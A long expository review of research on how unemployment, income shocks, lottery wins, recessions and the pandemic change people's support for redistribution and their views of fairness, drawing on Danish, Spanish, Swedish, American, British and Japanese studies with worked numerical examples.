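Unexpected falls in income had a different effect from unexpected unemployment. To measure these falls, Alt and colleagues asked people for the least and the most they could realistically expect to earn that year, and for the chance that they would end up in the lower half of that range. They counted a fall as a shock if income was more than one standard deviation below what the person expected. For example, two people might both expect to earn 500, but one thinks anything from 400 to 600 is equally likely and the other thinks anything from 200 to 800 is. The standard deviations are about 58 and 173, so if both earn 400, only the first has had a shock.

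Among Danes who thought success came mainly from effort, an unexpected fall in income lowered support for redistribution by 0.08 points on a five-point scale and went with a rise of about 5 percentage points in support for centre-right parties. Danes who gave luck at least as much credit as effort didn't turn against redistribution. Expected falls in income made no difference to either group.

Alt and colleagues suggest that people who believe in effort want less help after losing money because they blame government for their trouble, or because they see redistribution as something they pay for and undeserving people receive. Self-interest might also explain this. In the formal model in *Risk, Recession, and Declining Popular Demand for the Welfare State* (2015), hard times have two opposing effects. People with less money want to keep it and so resist taxes, while people who face more risk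 want more insurance. For workers on reduced hours, the wish to keep money may matter more, while for workers without a job, the need for insurance may. But the wish to keep money should also affect people who believe in luck, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The result is also fragile. When the researchers left out people with unusually high or low past incomes, the drop in support among believers in effort shrank from 0.08 to 0.03. With a standard error of 0.05, the smaller drop could easily be chance.

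Margalit's Republicans moved left after losing their jobs, while these Danes wanted less redistribution after losing income. The type of loss probably accounts for most of the difference. When Danes who believed in effort unexpectedly became unemployed, their support for the unemployed rose at least as much as other people's. The type of loss also mattered among the Americans, whose views on welfare barely changed after a large fall in income.

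The results also depend on what the survey asks. In Denmark, when people's answers were compared with their own earlier ones, unemployment mainly changed views on helping the unemployed, while income shocks mainly changed views on redistribution. Margalit's question about welfare spending is closer to the Danish question about helping the unemployed. It would be useful to know whether his Republicans also changed their views on taxing the rich to help the poor, since the Danish pattern suggests they might not have. But the Swedes who lost their jobs did become more favourable to redistribution in general, so the wording can't explain everything.

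National differences are harder to rule out. Danish insurance replaces all of a worker's pay up to about $3,000 a month for as long as two years, and the Danish economy was growing during the study. These facts could make job loss matter less in Denmark, but they don't do much to explain why an income loss would push people to the right.

### The same goals and different lessons

*Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics* (Piketty, 1995) shows that two people can reasonably draw opposite lessons from the same loss. In its model, all voters want to make the children of poor families as well off as possible. They disagree only about how much effort matters, and so about how much damage taxes do by discouraging it.

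Each generation of a family ends up with either a low or a high income. For a child of poor parents, the chance of a high income is

π + θe

where e is how hard she works, θ is how much work improves her chances, and π is the chance she would have with no effort at all. Children of rich parents have a higher π. Nobody knows the true values. People who believe in a high θ work harder, because they think it pays, and they want lower taxes, because they think taxes cost a lot of lost effort. In the simplest case, where a voter assumes that everyone shares her beliefs, her ideal tax rate is proportional to 1/θ². Halving her estimate of θ makes her want four times the tax.

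Experience may not correct people who are wrong about θ, because a family only sees how often it succeeds at the effort it actually makes. Suppose the true values are π = 0.2 and θ = 0.4, with units chosen so that each family's effort equals its own estimate of θ.

| Family's belief about θ | Effort | Belief about π | Success rate it expects | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
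| 0.4 (true) | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

All three families get exactly the results they expect. The first overestimates how much background matters and underestimates how much effort does, and the two mistakes cancel out. It could discover the truth by working much harder for a generation or two, but it sees no point in that. Piketty shows that watching other people narrows these disagreements but doesn't necessarily end them, because one can't easily tell how much of a neighbour's opinion comes from evidence and how much from his initial beliefs.

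The model fits an old pattern in voting. Across six countries between 1949 and 1966, an average of 72% of low-income voters with low-income parents voted for the left, compared with 49% of low-income voters whose parents had been better off. Among high-income voters, 38% of those whose parents had been less well off voted for the left, compared with 24% of those with high-income parents. Present self-interest alone would not produce these gaps, because voters with the same income voted differently depending on their parents' income.

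In the long run of Piketty's model, people no longer change their minds, and the pattern in the figures comes from sorting. Families that believe in effort work harder, so more of them get rich, and they keep their political views when they do. The figures therefore don't prove that moving up or down changes people's minds. Piketty also cites evidence that the effect of mobility almost vanishes after accounting for how a voter's parents voted. That fits O'Grady's case for the influence of family and early working life at least as well as it fits the idea that people learn from their own fortunes.

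Piketty's model shows that people can draw different political conclusions from the same setback. Someone who climbed without trying may decide that effort is overrated, while someone who worked hard and still lost money may blame bad luck or high taxes, depending on what she already believed. The Danish income shocks look consistent with this, although neither kind of shock changed people's beliefs about luck and effort, immediately or later. People seem to have interpreted their losses through those beliefs without revising them. A three-point question may miss small revisions, and families' beliefs in Piketty's model take generations to settle. But if the Danes learned anything within a few years, it was about their own risk rather than how people get ahead.

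### Telling learning from overreaction

A person can overreact to real news. Dana's jump from 4% to 20% is reasonable if she started with the equivalent of five years of evidence. If she had started with fifty years of evidence that included two losses, which also gives 4%, the layoff should have raised her estimate only to 3 in 51, or 5.9%. Learners who know more should change their estimates less, which might be one reason recessions matter more to the young.

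People do badly on this test. *Personal Experiences and Expectations about Aggregate Outcomes* (Kuchler and Zafar, 2019) found in American survey data that people who became unemployed grew more pessimistic about national unemployment, even though one person's layoff is very weak evidence about a national labour market. An earlier version (Kuchler and Zafar, 2015) reported that the size of the change was unrelated to how informative the experience was, and that less sophisticated people generalised more.

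Reminders offer another test of whether people are only learning from new information, because remembering an old hardship adds none. In *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues prompted Dutch respondents to recall a past financial or health problem before asking them about inflation and house prices, and the prompt changed their answers. People who were only learning would have given the same answers with or without it. Both studies concern forecasts about the economy. A person's views on benefits depend more on her own risk, and her own layoff is much better evidence about that than about the economy. The Danes in the study by Alt, Jensen and colleagues were fairly selective about which news they used to judge their own risk.

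A person's view can fade even if she is learning correctly from experience, so fading alone doesn't show that she overreacted. After her layoff, Dana puts her risk at 20%. A year later, her estimate will be 17.1% if she has kept her new job and 31.4% if she has lost it. Weighted by their chances, these average 20%. In a study that follows only people who found work and kept it, support will therefore fall even if everyone is learning perfectly. To find overreaction, researchers would have to follow everyone who lost a job, including those who lost another, and check whether average support still falls.

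Researchers could also check whether people's estimates come true. If workers who have just been through a layoff put their risk at 20%, and about 20% of them are out of work the next year, they have learned something correct. If only 10% are, they have overreacted. The comparison has to include people who never lost a job, because they may be wrong as well. Balleer, Duernecker and Forstner (2026) found that German workers overestimate the chance of leaving their job within two years by about 6 percentage points, or 45%. Unemployed Germans overestimate their chance of finding work within two years by a similar number of points, so hardship doesn't simply make people too gloomy. The Danish panel has the stated risks and official records needed for this check, and could show whether people judge their risk better before or after a first layoff.

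## Self-interest and changed ideas of fairness

Being short of money and fearing another layoff change what a person wants for herself. Hardship may also change what she thinks is right. A woman who loses her job might decide that people who do well at work have a weaker claim to their earnings than she used to think, even if they are strangers whose money will never affect her own. That would be a new moral view, which she could hold whether or not she ever received benefits.

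Her opinion about taxes can't show whether this has happened, because selfishness and a new principle can lead to the same answer, as in the earlier example of dividing 100. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a choice that doesn't affect the woman's own money.

### A game about other people's money

Barr, Miller and Ubeda based their measure on such a choice in *The Moral Consequences of Becoming Unemployed*. They ran the same experiment in Spain in the spring of 2013 and again a year later, with people who were between 18 and 35 when they signed up. The participants lived in Bilbao, where unemployment was about 15%, and Cordoba, where it was above 30%.

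Participants first spent seven minutes sorting blue and yellow gravel into or out of small pots. They then played a game in anonymous groups of four, whose members started with €16, €12, €10 and €6. In about two thirds of the sessions, people earned their starting amounts, with those who had sorted more gravel getting more money. In the other sessions, the starting amounts were random. Each player received a tray with a section for every member of the group and moved the €1 counters between sections however she liked. The researchers then picked one of the four trays at random and paid everyone according to it.

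A player could be selfish, since she could keep as much as she wanted. But the measure of fairness depends only on how she divided the rest among the other three players. Suppose she started with €10 and the others with €16, €12 and €6. She might leave them €12, €8 and €4, or she might leave them €8 each. She keeps €20 either way, so she has no selfish reason to prefer one division to the other. But only the first division leaves more to the people who started with more.

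Barr and her co-authors summarise this as a slope, which is how much more a player gives someone for each extra euro that person started with. In the example, the slope is about 0.8 for the first division and zero for the second. A slope of 1 means the player fully respected the differences between the others' starting amounts. People recognise earned entitlement if their slopes are higher when gravel sorting decided the starting amounts than when chance did.

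The average slopes were as follows.

| Group | How players got their starting amounts | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in work or full-time education | Earned | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Stayed in work or full-time education | Random | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Became unemployed between the rounds | Earned | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Became unemployed between the rounds | Random | −0.04 | 0.08 |

In 2013, people who would later become unemployed gave someone about €2.10 more if that person had earned €10 more. A year later they gave only €0.50 more, and any difference in how they treated earned and random amounts was no longer detectable. Among people who stayed in work or education, the extra amount given rose from €2.40 to €3.40.

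The measure doesn't exclude selfishness completely. A player who takes everything leaves the others nothing, so her slope is zero, like that of an egalitarian who gives the others equal shares. Seven people became this selfish in the second round, and leaving them out did not change the result. Milder selfishness could also matter, because a player who keeps more has less left to divide unequally. In the sessions with earned amounts, people who became unemployed went from keeping about 38% of the money to keeping about 53%, while the others went from 42% to 49%. Barr and colleagues found that these increases did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Even if the difference is real, it can't explain much of the fall in the slope of the newly unemployed. If they had only shrunk everyone else's share in proportion, their slope would have fallen from 0.21 to about 0.16, but it fell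 to 0.05.

### How far the Spanish result can be trusted

The sample is small. Of the 151 people who fit the comparison, 41 became unemployed, and only 23 of those played with earned amounts. In 2013, five of the 23 left every counter where it was, which gives each of them a slope of 1. Five divided by 23 is 0.22, so these five could account for the group's entire first slope. No one in the group left the counters alone in 2014. The number who did so also fell in the comparison group, though less sharply, from eleven of 65 to seven.

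The main estimate of the effect of becoming unemployed is −0.43, which is larger than the fall from 0.21 to 0.05 because it combines three changes. The newly unemployed gave less weight to earned amounts, which contributes 0.16, and more weight to random amounts, which contributes 0.12. The remaining 0.15 arises because people who kept their jobs or stayed in education came to recognise earned entitlement more. Including this last change makes sense only if the newly unemployed would have changed in the same way had they stayed in work or education. The standard error is 0.135, so an estimate smaller than about 0.27 in size would not have been statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to overstate it, and the true effect is probably smaller than 0.43.

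Barr and colleagues also could not assign unemployment at random. Something else, such as worsening health or a growing belief that life is a matter of fate, may have both made people lose their jobs and changed their sense of fairness. They measured health, fatalism and effort at the gravel task, and controlling for these hardly changed the estimate. Nearly half of the first-round participants did not return for the second round, although in the first round they had looked much like those who did return.

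A larger comparison gives the result some support. It covers 941 plays of the game by everyone who took part in either year, including those who were unemployed from the start. The slope was 0.26 higher for earned than for random amounts among people who were not unemployed, and 0.11 higher among those who were. This suggests that unemployed people still recognise earned entitlement, but less than others do. Because the comparison is between different people, it can't show that unemployment changed anyone.

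Barr and her co-authors explain the change by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A person who thinks people should live on what they earn must, once she earns nothing, either accept a much lower standard of living or take money she feels she has no right to. If she stops believing in earned entitlement, she avoids both. This would be a sincere change of principle that began in self-interest, much like that of the laboratory participants who credited luck once their own incomes were low. She would then apply the new principle to strangers in a game, even though she gains nothing by it.

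### Danish views of fairness and income rank

The Danish survey by Hvidberg and colleagues is far larger but relies on what people say. Respondents rated the income differences among people born in the same year as themselves, from 1 for completely fair to 7 for completely unfair. The researchers then used official registers to find what had happened to each respondent. They compared people who had the same income rank (their percentile among people of the same age) and similar characteristics in 2008. Some of these people went through one of four events between 2012 and 2017.

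| Event | Share of people affected | Difference in income rank | Difference in perceived unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started to receive disability benefits | 0.7% | −17.7 | +0.67 |
| Unemployed for three months or more in a year | 5.3% | −9.5 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected hospital visit | 55.6% | −1.8 | +0.19 |
| Promotion to a management job | 6.7% | +8.5 | −0.19 |

People who had suffered a setback thought inequality less fair, and people who had risen thought it fairer. The differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and the disability figure is imprecise because it comes from about 30 people.

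Respondents answered the fairness question only once, in 2019, so nobody can check whether their views already differed before the event. Hvidberg and colleagues accept that the events may not have caused the differences, and the hospital figure is a reason to take that warning seriously. If a hospital visit affected views only by lowering a person's rank, and rank mattered as much as it seems to after unemployment, the visit should have raised perceived unfairness by about 0.06. The observed difference is three times as large. Illness may make people more aware of bad luck, or people who fall ill may already have had different views of fairness.

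The experiment in which half the respondents learned their true ranks avoids this problem because those respondents were chosen at random. The average increase in perceived unfairness came entirely from people who had overestimated their rank, whose rating rose by 0.14. Ratings did not change detectably among people who had underestimated their rank.

Simple self-interest doesn't explain this lopsided response, because it should also make people more accepting of inequality when they get good news about their rank. Bad news may affect people more than good news. People may also have learned something about inequality itself from the bad news. Danes with low incomes tend to overestimate their rank because they underestimate what others earn, so a woman who learns that she is at the 20th percentile rather than the 35th also learns that many people earn more than she thought. She could then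 call inequality less fair without changing her principles.

People's views of fairness also followed their present rank more closely than their past one. A Dane at the 80th percentile rated inequality about one point less unfair than a Dane at the 20th. When the researchers ranked people by their fathers' incomes when the respondents were teenagers, the gap was only about 0.2 points. *Social Position and Fairness Views* (Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva, 2021) reports that whether people placed themselves on the left or the right had less to do with their present rank and more to do with their past ranks and their fathers' positions. Political views also changed much less than fairness views in response to the four events and the information about rank.

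The stability of political views fits O'Grady's argument that people form them through their families and early working lives. It is more surprising that ideas of fairness change so easily, since one might expect people to change their moral principles less readily than their party or political label.

If fairness views follow present rank, a new idea of fairness may fade when a person's fortunes recover. The laid-off Americans in the panel who returned to their old opinion of welfare after finding work may therefore have changed their idea of fairness twice, which weakens the inference that it probably never changed. The Danish data don't settle this, because the researchers compared different people and did not follow anyone through a fall and a recovery. Past rank is also a rough guide to present rank, so it would be related to fairness views even if only present rank mattered.

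Five of the Spanish participants lost their jobs soon after the first round and found new ones just before the second. Barr and colleagues counted them as unemployed. Counting them as employed instead made the estimated effect of unemployment slightly larger. One would expect this if the five had gone back to thinking like people with jobs, but five people are far too few to establish that they had.

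### What lottery winners come to believe

Prizes offer a test of how good fortune changes people's views, because winners have done nothing to earn the money. The Swedish winners whom Brännlund and colleagues surveyed became more hostile to taxes on wealth, inheritance and property. Sweden had abolished these taxes between 2005 and 2008, so the survey asked about bringing them back. For each $100,000 won, support fell by 0.057 of a standard deviation for the wealth tax, 0.036 for the inheritance tax and 0.030 for the property tax. Winning had no detectable effect on views of the tax on capital income, which Swedes were still paying.

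The amounts at stake may explain why winners disliked the wealth tax most. The researchers calculate that the old wealth tax would cost a winner of $100,000 up to $803 a year, while the prize would add only about $343 a year to her tax on income from capital. People may also resent a tax on what they already have more than a tax on new income.

The earlier finding that winners did not come to believe more in hard work is fairly secure. They moved slightly towards crediting luck and connections, by 0.028 of a standard deviation for each $100,000 won. That shift could be due to chance, but the data rule out all but a tiny increase in the belief in hard work.

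The survey found no detectable change in moral values either, but this result is less relevant than it sounds. The researchers asked whether various kinds of behaviour are morally defensible, to test whether people who come into money become more relaxed about buying things they had considered immoral. Someone's answers could stay the same while her view of inequality changed completely.

Lottery winners seem to feel that the money is theirs. Brännlund and colleagues cite earlier research on Swedish lotteries in which married winners kept most of the prize for themselves and cut their working hours more than their spouses did. So people can apparently feel entitled to a windfall, and object to paying tax on it, without coming to believe that success comes from hard work.

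The American evidence is similar. Powdthavee and Oswald describe a study by Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) of about 340 lottery winners, who were more hostile to taxes than a comparison group, especially to estate taxes. There were also signs that winners opposed government redistribution, but these were on the edge of statistical significance. Doherty and his colleagues questioned people only once, so they could not observe anyone's views changing. The Swedish researchers discuss another American study, Peterson (2016), which found that winners moved to the right only if they had not previously registered with a party.

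The British study by Powdthavee and Oswald is the exception, because people with larger wins not only moved towards the Conservatives but also became more sympathetic to the idea that ordinary people already get a fair share of the country's wealth. That is much closer to a view about fairness than anything that changed in Sweden. The British panel recorded people's views in the year they won, so it may have captured a reaction that had faded by the time of the Swedish survey years later. But the British effects are so large that they are hard to believe. A prize of a few hundred or a few thousand pounds should not change a person's politics more than a lifetime of higher pay, yet Brännlund and colleagues put the effects at orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary differences in opinion between people with higher and lower incomes.

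### Why a lost job and a windfall might have different effects

Unemployment seems to have changed how people in Spain and Denmark thought about fairness, while a large prize made Swedes dislike certain taxes and changed little else. One possible reason is that the Spanish participants had become unemployed within the previous year and nearly all were still out of work, while even the most recent Swedish winners had had five years to get used to the money and spend some of it.

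Time since winning seems to matter for views on taxes. When Brännlund and colleagues estimated the effect by year of winning, it was 0.108 of a standard deviation per $100,000 for someone who had just won, against 0.044 for the whole sample. This decline over time is not quite statistically significant, but it closely matches the rate at which winners use up the money. If they spend 5% of the prize each year, the effect per $100,000 they still have is 0.113, almost the same as for a new winner. Views that follow the money people have left this closely look like self-interest, and the change would be temporary. But time doesn't explain why winners' belief in hard work didn't grow, because that effect, unlike most of the others, was not stronger among recent winners.

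People may also react more strongly to losses than to gains. The Danish experiment fits this idea, since only those who received bad news about their rank changed their minds. But the data on promotions are evidence against it. Danes who had become managers found inequality fairer by about 0.02 points for each percentile they had risen, while those who had become unemployed found it less fair by about 0.03 points for each percentile they had fallen. If these differences are real effects, a gain can change a person's idea of fairness nearly as much as a loss can.

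A promotion differs from a prize because it comes through work. A new manager can easily believe that she earned her position, and may conclude that other people earned theirs. A lottery winner would find it harder to think this way. The Spanish results also suggest that work matters more than money. Fifteen of the 41 people who became unemployed had been students, who probably lost little income when they left education. Barr and colleagues could not distinguish the change in this group from that among people who had lost jobs, and they conclude that the cause was being unemployed rather than being poorer. Only nine former students played for earned amounts, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. But the result agrees with the American panel, in which losing a job changed people's views on welfare and losing income mostly didn't.

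Some windfalls do change beliefs. Brännlund and colleagues contrast their result with two studies in which people who gained wealth came to attribute success less to luck. In one, by Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), squatters in Argentina had received legal title to their land. The other examined a housing lottery in Ethiopia, although Hvidberg and colleagues cite an earlier version of that study as finding no change in views on inequality. A home or a plot of land may change a poor family's life far more than a $100,000 prize, worth about $6,000 a year over 20 years, changes a Swede's.

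The Swedish survey may have been too small to detect a change in ideas of fairness. A prize of $100,000 moved a winner up by about 4.4 percentiles in wealth and 2.3 in income from capital, and slightly down in earnings. In Denmark, a rise of one percentile went with a fall of 0.016 points in perceived unfairness. If the same held in Sweden, the prize would have lowered perceived unfairness by 0.04 to 0.07 points, or roughly 2.5 to 5% of a standard deviation. The Swedish researchers could detect effects of about 3% of a standard deviation or more, so they might well have missed a change of this size, especially after winners had spent much of the money.

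They did have enough data to test the stronger claim that richer people oppose redistribution and believe in hard work because they have more money. Among Swedes who had won little, each additional $10,000 of yearly income was associated with an increase of 0.062 standard deviations in opposition to redistribution and 0.042 in belief in hard work. For prizes worth the same amount per year, the estimated changes were −0.002 and −0.047. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference between the income and prize estimates. Most of the difference between rich and poor on these two questions must therefore come from something other than the money, such as how people got it or the families they grew up in.

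## Recessions and the views of whole populations

In the United States, average support for more welfare spending fell after 2007, even though many people lost their jobs in the recession and people who lose their jobs usually want more welfare spending. In the panel that Margalit followed from July 2007 to March 2011, support fell from 55% to 47%, while those who lost their jobs became much more supportive.

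### How the average fell while job losers' support rose

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put US unemployment at 4.7% in July 2007 and 9.0% in March 2011, a rise of 4.3 percentage points. Losing a job raised a person's support by about 24 points compared with people who kept theirs, so the extra job losers added only about 1 point to the average (24 × 0.043). The rest of the movement must have come from a general change that affected everyone:

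change in average = general change + effect of extra job losses

−8 = −9 + 1

On these figures, support fell by about 9 points among people who kept their jobs and rose by about 15 among people who lost them. About 38% of the population would have had to lose their jobs for layoffs to cancel the general fall, a larger share than was out of work in the worst year of the Great Depression.

The 4.3-point figure excludes people who lost a job and found another before the last interview. If 15% of the population had lost a job during those four years, and all of them had kept the full 24-point increase, layoffs would have added 3.6 points. Even that is less than half of the general fall, and most of the increase disappeared once people found work.

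Any explanation therefore has to be about people who kept their jobs. Support fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans, with the largest relative drop among Republicans.

Something similar happened in Britain, where average opinion moved towards lower taxes and spending when the financial crisis hit. Barnes and Hicks, in *Risk, Recession, and Declining Popular Demand for the Welfare State*, used a panel that the British Election Study interviewed five times between 2005 and 2010. People placed themselves on a scale from cutting taxes a lot and spending much less on health and social services to raising taxes a lot and spending much more. By 2010, the average had moved less than halfway back to its position before the crisis.

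Public opinion does not always move this way in a downturn. Barnes and Hicks cite American research in which rising unemployment made the public more liberal, and British research in which it raised support for spending on education but not on health. They also cite a study of 40 years of American opinion that found little response to recessions. So the years after 2007 may have been unusual, and an explanation that predicts a fall in every recession would not fit these findings.

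### Why people who kept their jobs changed their minds

Margalit thinks the public worried more about growing budget deficits and higher future taxes than about the safety net. This fits his data, but he inferred it from the overall pattern and did not test it directly.

Barnes and Hicks turn the worry about public money into a formal model. A government taxes earnings at a rate τ and pays everyone the same flat amount. It must balance its budget, and people work less as the tax rises. Let y be a person's wage and θ her own chance of being in work. Let A be what the average person would earn if there were no tax, counting people out of work as earning nothing. If she values income by its logarithm, as Dana did earlier, her preferred tax rate is

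τ = y(1 − θ) / (y(1 + θ) − A)

When more people are out of work, A falls, and so does her preferred rate, because the same tax now raises less money for benefits. When her own job becomes less safe, θ falls and her preferred rate rises. Barnes and Hicks conclude that the theory of welfare as insurance was right about individuals, but that other scholars were wrong to assume that what is true of one worker at risk must be true of a country at risk.

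Suppose a worker earns the average wage of 100, and the unemployment rate and her own risk of unemployment are both 5%. A is then 95, and the formula gives her a preferred tax of 5%. If unemployment rises to 8% but her own risk stays the same, A falls to 92 and she wants 4.85%. If her own risk also rises to 8%, she wants 8%. The pressure on the budget therefore lowers her preferred rate by 0.15 points, while the extra risk raises it by more than 3. Average support can fall in the model only if most workers think the recession hasn't made their own jobs less safe, and even then the fall is very small.

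In the British data, the budget seems to matter much more than this. In the analysis with the most control variables, a 2.7-point rise in national unemployment, roughly the rise Britain experienced, goes with a 2.9-point fall in support for more taxes and spending on a 0-to-100 scale. The same rise in unemployment within a person's own occupation goes with a 1.7-point increase in support. But when Barnes and Hicks compare each person only with herself at other times, the two effects shrink to about 0.8 and 0.6 points, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the population's average income had a clear effect in every version of the analysis, and people wanted more taxes and spending when it was higher.

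National unemployment also took only five values in this study, one for each round of interviews, so anything else that put British voters off public spending between 2008 and 2010 would look like an effect of unemployment. Barnes and Hicks were concerned that voters might have turned against left-wing policies because a Labour government presided over the crisis. They found similar results in Margalit's American panel, which helps address this concern because a Republican government was in office when the crisis began, although a Democrat was president during the last three of the four rounds of interviews. They also looked for the effect of deficits in Eurobarometer surveys from 32 countries and report that the results support their account. A weakness of such surveys is that people who already dislike public spending have a ready reason to call the deficit a problem.

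In the American panel, people who lost income barely changed their views of welfare compared with people whose incomes held up, which suggests that people did not turn against welfare to protect their own incomes. Changes in a person's own income made no clear difference in Britain either, though the researchers had to estimate incomes for three of the five rounds. For the Danes described earlier, an unexpected loss of income did lower support for redistribution, but only among those who believed that success comes from effort. Fear of future taxes is a more plausible explanation than lost income, because people whose pay has not changed can feel it too.

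A recession might instead make people more selfish in general, whatever happens to their own pay. Giuliano and Spilimbergo cite an experiment by Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2015) that found more selfish behaviour in the Great Recession. In the earlier model of two people dividing 100, greater selfishness would be a fall in β, the weight a person puts on fairness. If β falls from 5 to 4, the amount she wants beyond her fair share rises from 20 to 25. That would be a change in her preferences in the strict sense, not in her beliefs. But a laboratory game can't show how much of the 8-point fall in national support for welfare came from selfishness.

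In *A Broken Public?*, Manza and Brooks find that American support for government social programmes dropped sharply between 2008 and 2010. But when they followed the same people over time, and when they compared repeated surveys, changes in economic circumstances had little effect on opinions about policy. The party people identified with mattered most. They also considered whether the new federal programmes of the recession and the Obama presidency had driven voters away from government, and found evidence against this in other surveys.

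Party loyalty explains the Republicans' sharp turn better than the change among Democrats. A Democrat who took her views from her party would have had little reason to want less welfare in 2010, when a Democratic president was defending public spending. Since Democratic support fell in Margalit's panel too, something besides loyalty must have contributed, unless the two surveys' questions differ too much for their results to be compared.

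Fear of losing one's own job can't explain the fall in average support, because that fear increases support. Unemployment rose in every British occupation from the start of 2008, and in the Danish research on friends of friends, news of layoffs in people's own line of work raised their support for unemployment insurance. Average support would probably have fallen further if everyone had still felt as secure in their jobs as before.

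Distrust could lower support for redistribution even among people who dislike inequality as much as ever, since they may doubt that government will spend the money well. Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe a study by Algan and colleagues (2017) of European regions before and after the financial crisis. Where unemployment rose by one standard deviation, trust in parliament fell by 3.6 percentage points. Trust in other people did not change, and trust in the police rose, so people seem to have blamed politicians in particular.

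Higher benefit spending may explain some of the fall, even if voters' preferences stayed the same. Benefit spending rises automatically in a recession because more people claim. Suppose a voter wants the government to spend 10 on welfare. In a good year it spends 8, so she tells a pollster she wants more. In a recession it spends 11, so she says she wants less, although her preferred amount is still 10. Manza and Brooks's evidence against a backlash to the new federal programmes weakens this explanation somewhat, but a voter could react to total spending without being hostile to the programmes.

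Worry about future taxes and the automatic growth of spending seem to best explain a fall among voters of every party. Party loyalty probably made the fall steeper on the right. None of the studies measured all of these causes in the same people, so nobody can say how much of the 9-point fall each one caused.

### The pandemic as a comparison

The 2020 pandemic hit far more households at once than the financial crisis did. Briscese, Grignani and Stapleton (2022), in *Crises and Political Polarization*, interviewed a representative sample of Americans seven times between April and October that year. Of the 1,076 people who took part in both the first and last rounds, about 38% had lost at least a fifth of their household income between one month and another.

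People who suffered a direct shock, such as losing income or having someone close to them in hospital with the virus, became more supportive of welfare spending, especially on policies they thought would help them. Living in a county with many cases or a large drop in consumer spending had no similar effect. A similar split between people who were hit and people who were only nearby appeared in the Great Recession.

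The effect of income losses here is surprising, because they hardly mattered in Margalit's panel. But many households that lost a fifth of their income in 2020 must have lost it because someone was out of work, so the two studies' findings may differ less than they seem to.

Briscese and colleagues also found one way party loyalty could change opinions about policy. Republicans who followed mainly Republican-leaning news tended to underestimate the death rate from the virus, and Democrats who followed mainly Democratic-leaning news tended to overestimate it. People who followed one-sided news changed their policy views less after a personal shock, and the parties moved further apart. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the sample a link to the official death rate. This made their estimates more accurate and changed how they judged the authorities' handling of the crisis,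 and the effect was still present four months later. Some apparent party loyalty may therefore be a mistaken belief about the facts, which a pollster could correct.

In Japan, Yamamura and Ohtake (2026), in *Preference for redistribution and institutional trust*, surveyed the same people three times between 2016 and 2018 and three times between 2021 and 2024. Average agreement that government should reduce the gap between rich and poor hardly changed, going from 3.61 to 3.60 on a five-point scale. But support among people in households with above-median incomes fell by about 0.3 points relative to support among people in poorer households. If the two groups are about the same size, support fell by about 0.16 points in the richer half and rose by about 0.14 in the poorer half.

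Before the pandemic, richer Japanese people were slightly more in favour of redistribution than poorer ones, the opposite of what self-interest would predict. Afterwards they were slightly less in favour. Yamamura and Ohtake suggest that higher earners expected to pay for the relief programmes and lost confidence in the government that ran them. Fraud was in the news, and officials had uncovered more than 1,600 false claims, worth about 53 billion yen, for one employment subsidy. Higher earners who trusted the government did not turn against redistribution.

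Yamamura and Ohtake attribute the change mainly to a loss of trust, but trust fell only slightly. The share of people in the top two of five categories of trust went from 21% to 19%, and the share in the second-lowest category from 21% to 25%. A change this small could hardly produce a 0.3-point shift by itself. It seems more likely that higher earners who had never trusted the government much began to mind paying for its programmes once those programmes became expensive. The data can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not establish whether trust causes support for redistribution.

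Other evidence on the pandemic is mixed. In the German data that Zola and colleagues used, workers in general temporarily became more supportive of the unemployed. Yamamura and Ohtake cite another German panel, by Bellani and colleagues (2023), in which higher infection rates lowered support for redistribution by reducing trust. UCLA Anderson Review's *When the Economy Goes South, Political Opinions Veer Right* describes research by Rees-Jones and colleagues (2022) in which people in places with many deaths were more likely to support long-term unemployment insurance and government healthcare. Misfortune might seem less deserved in a pandemic than in a recession because disease strikes people regardless of effort, but researchers have not established this.

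### Elections after a crisis

Voting records cover many more crises than opinion panels do. In *Electoral responses to economic crises*, Margalit and Solodoch (2025) studied parties and voters in 24 countries over more than half a century and found that crises tend to favour the right.

They give three reasons. Voters turn against whichever party was leading the government when the crisis began. After a crisis, voters also care more about the issues on which people usually prefer right-wing parties. And when a centre-right party is in charge, its disappointed voters often move further right, to a nationalist party, instead of to the left. Nationalist votes can then help keep the centre-right in power even after many of its own voters have left.

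Suppose, for example, that the left has 48% of the vote, the centre-right 42% and a nationalist party 10%, and that a crisis always costs the governing party 6 points. If the left is in government and all 6 points go to the centre-right, the right as a whole rises from 52% to 58%. If the centre-right is in government, 4 of its 6 points might go to the nationalists and 2 to the left, so the right as a whole only falls to 50%. Averaged over the two crises, the right gains 2 points, even if no voter changes her mind about redistribution.

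A swing to the right in elections is weak evidence that people want less redistribution. Giuliano and Spilimbergo cite a study of 20 countries between 1870 and 2014 in which the vote shares of far-right parties grew by about 30% in the five years after a financial crisis, but many of those voters may have wanted generous benefits for people they regarded as members of their own nation. Similarly, the Danes who unexpectedly became unemployed turned against the governing parties without any general move to the left.

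The length of a downturn may affect whether governments shift to the left or right. In *Economic Downturns and Political Competition Since the 1870s*, Lindvall (2017) recorded over more than 140 years whether the heads of government in 27 democracies came from the left, centre or right. After a single year of falling consumption per person, a shift to the right was more likely than a shift to the left. After two or more such years in a row, governments of all kinds were more likely to fall. Only downturns that were both long and deep raised the chance of a shift to the left.

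Lindvall's explanation resembles the arithmetic above. A short downturn harms few people, so middle-income voters mainly worry about the taxes they will pay to support others, but a long one harms many more. In rich democracies between 1960 and 2009, unemployment was on average 0.6 percentage points above its starting level after one year of a downturn, 1.8 after two, 4.1 after three and 9.0 after four, although only three downturns lasted that long.

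Job losses alone would not be enough to reverse a shift in public opinion. If losing a job raises a person's support for welfare by 24 points, a 9-point rise in unemployment adds only 2.2 points to average support, far less than the 8 points that support fell in the United States. Lindvall also points to falling house prices and to debts that affect farmers and small businesses as well as workers. His argument holds only if the harm is this widespread or if people who escape it stop worrying about taxes.

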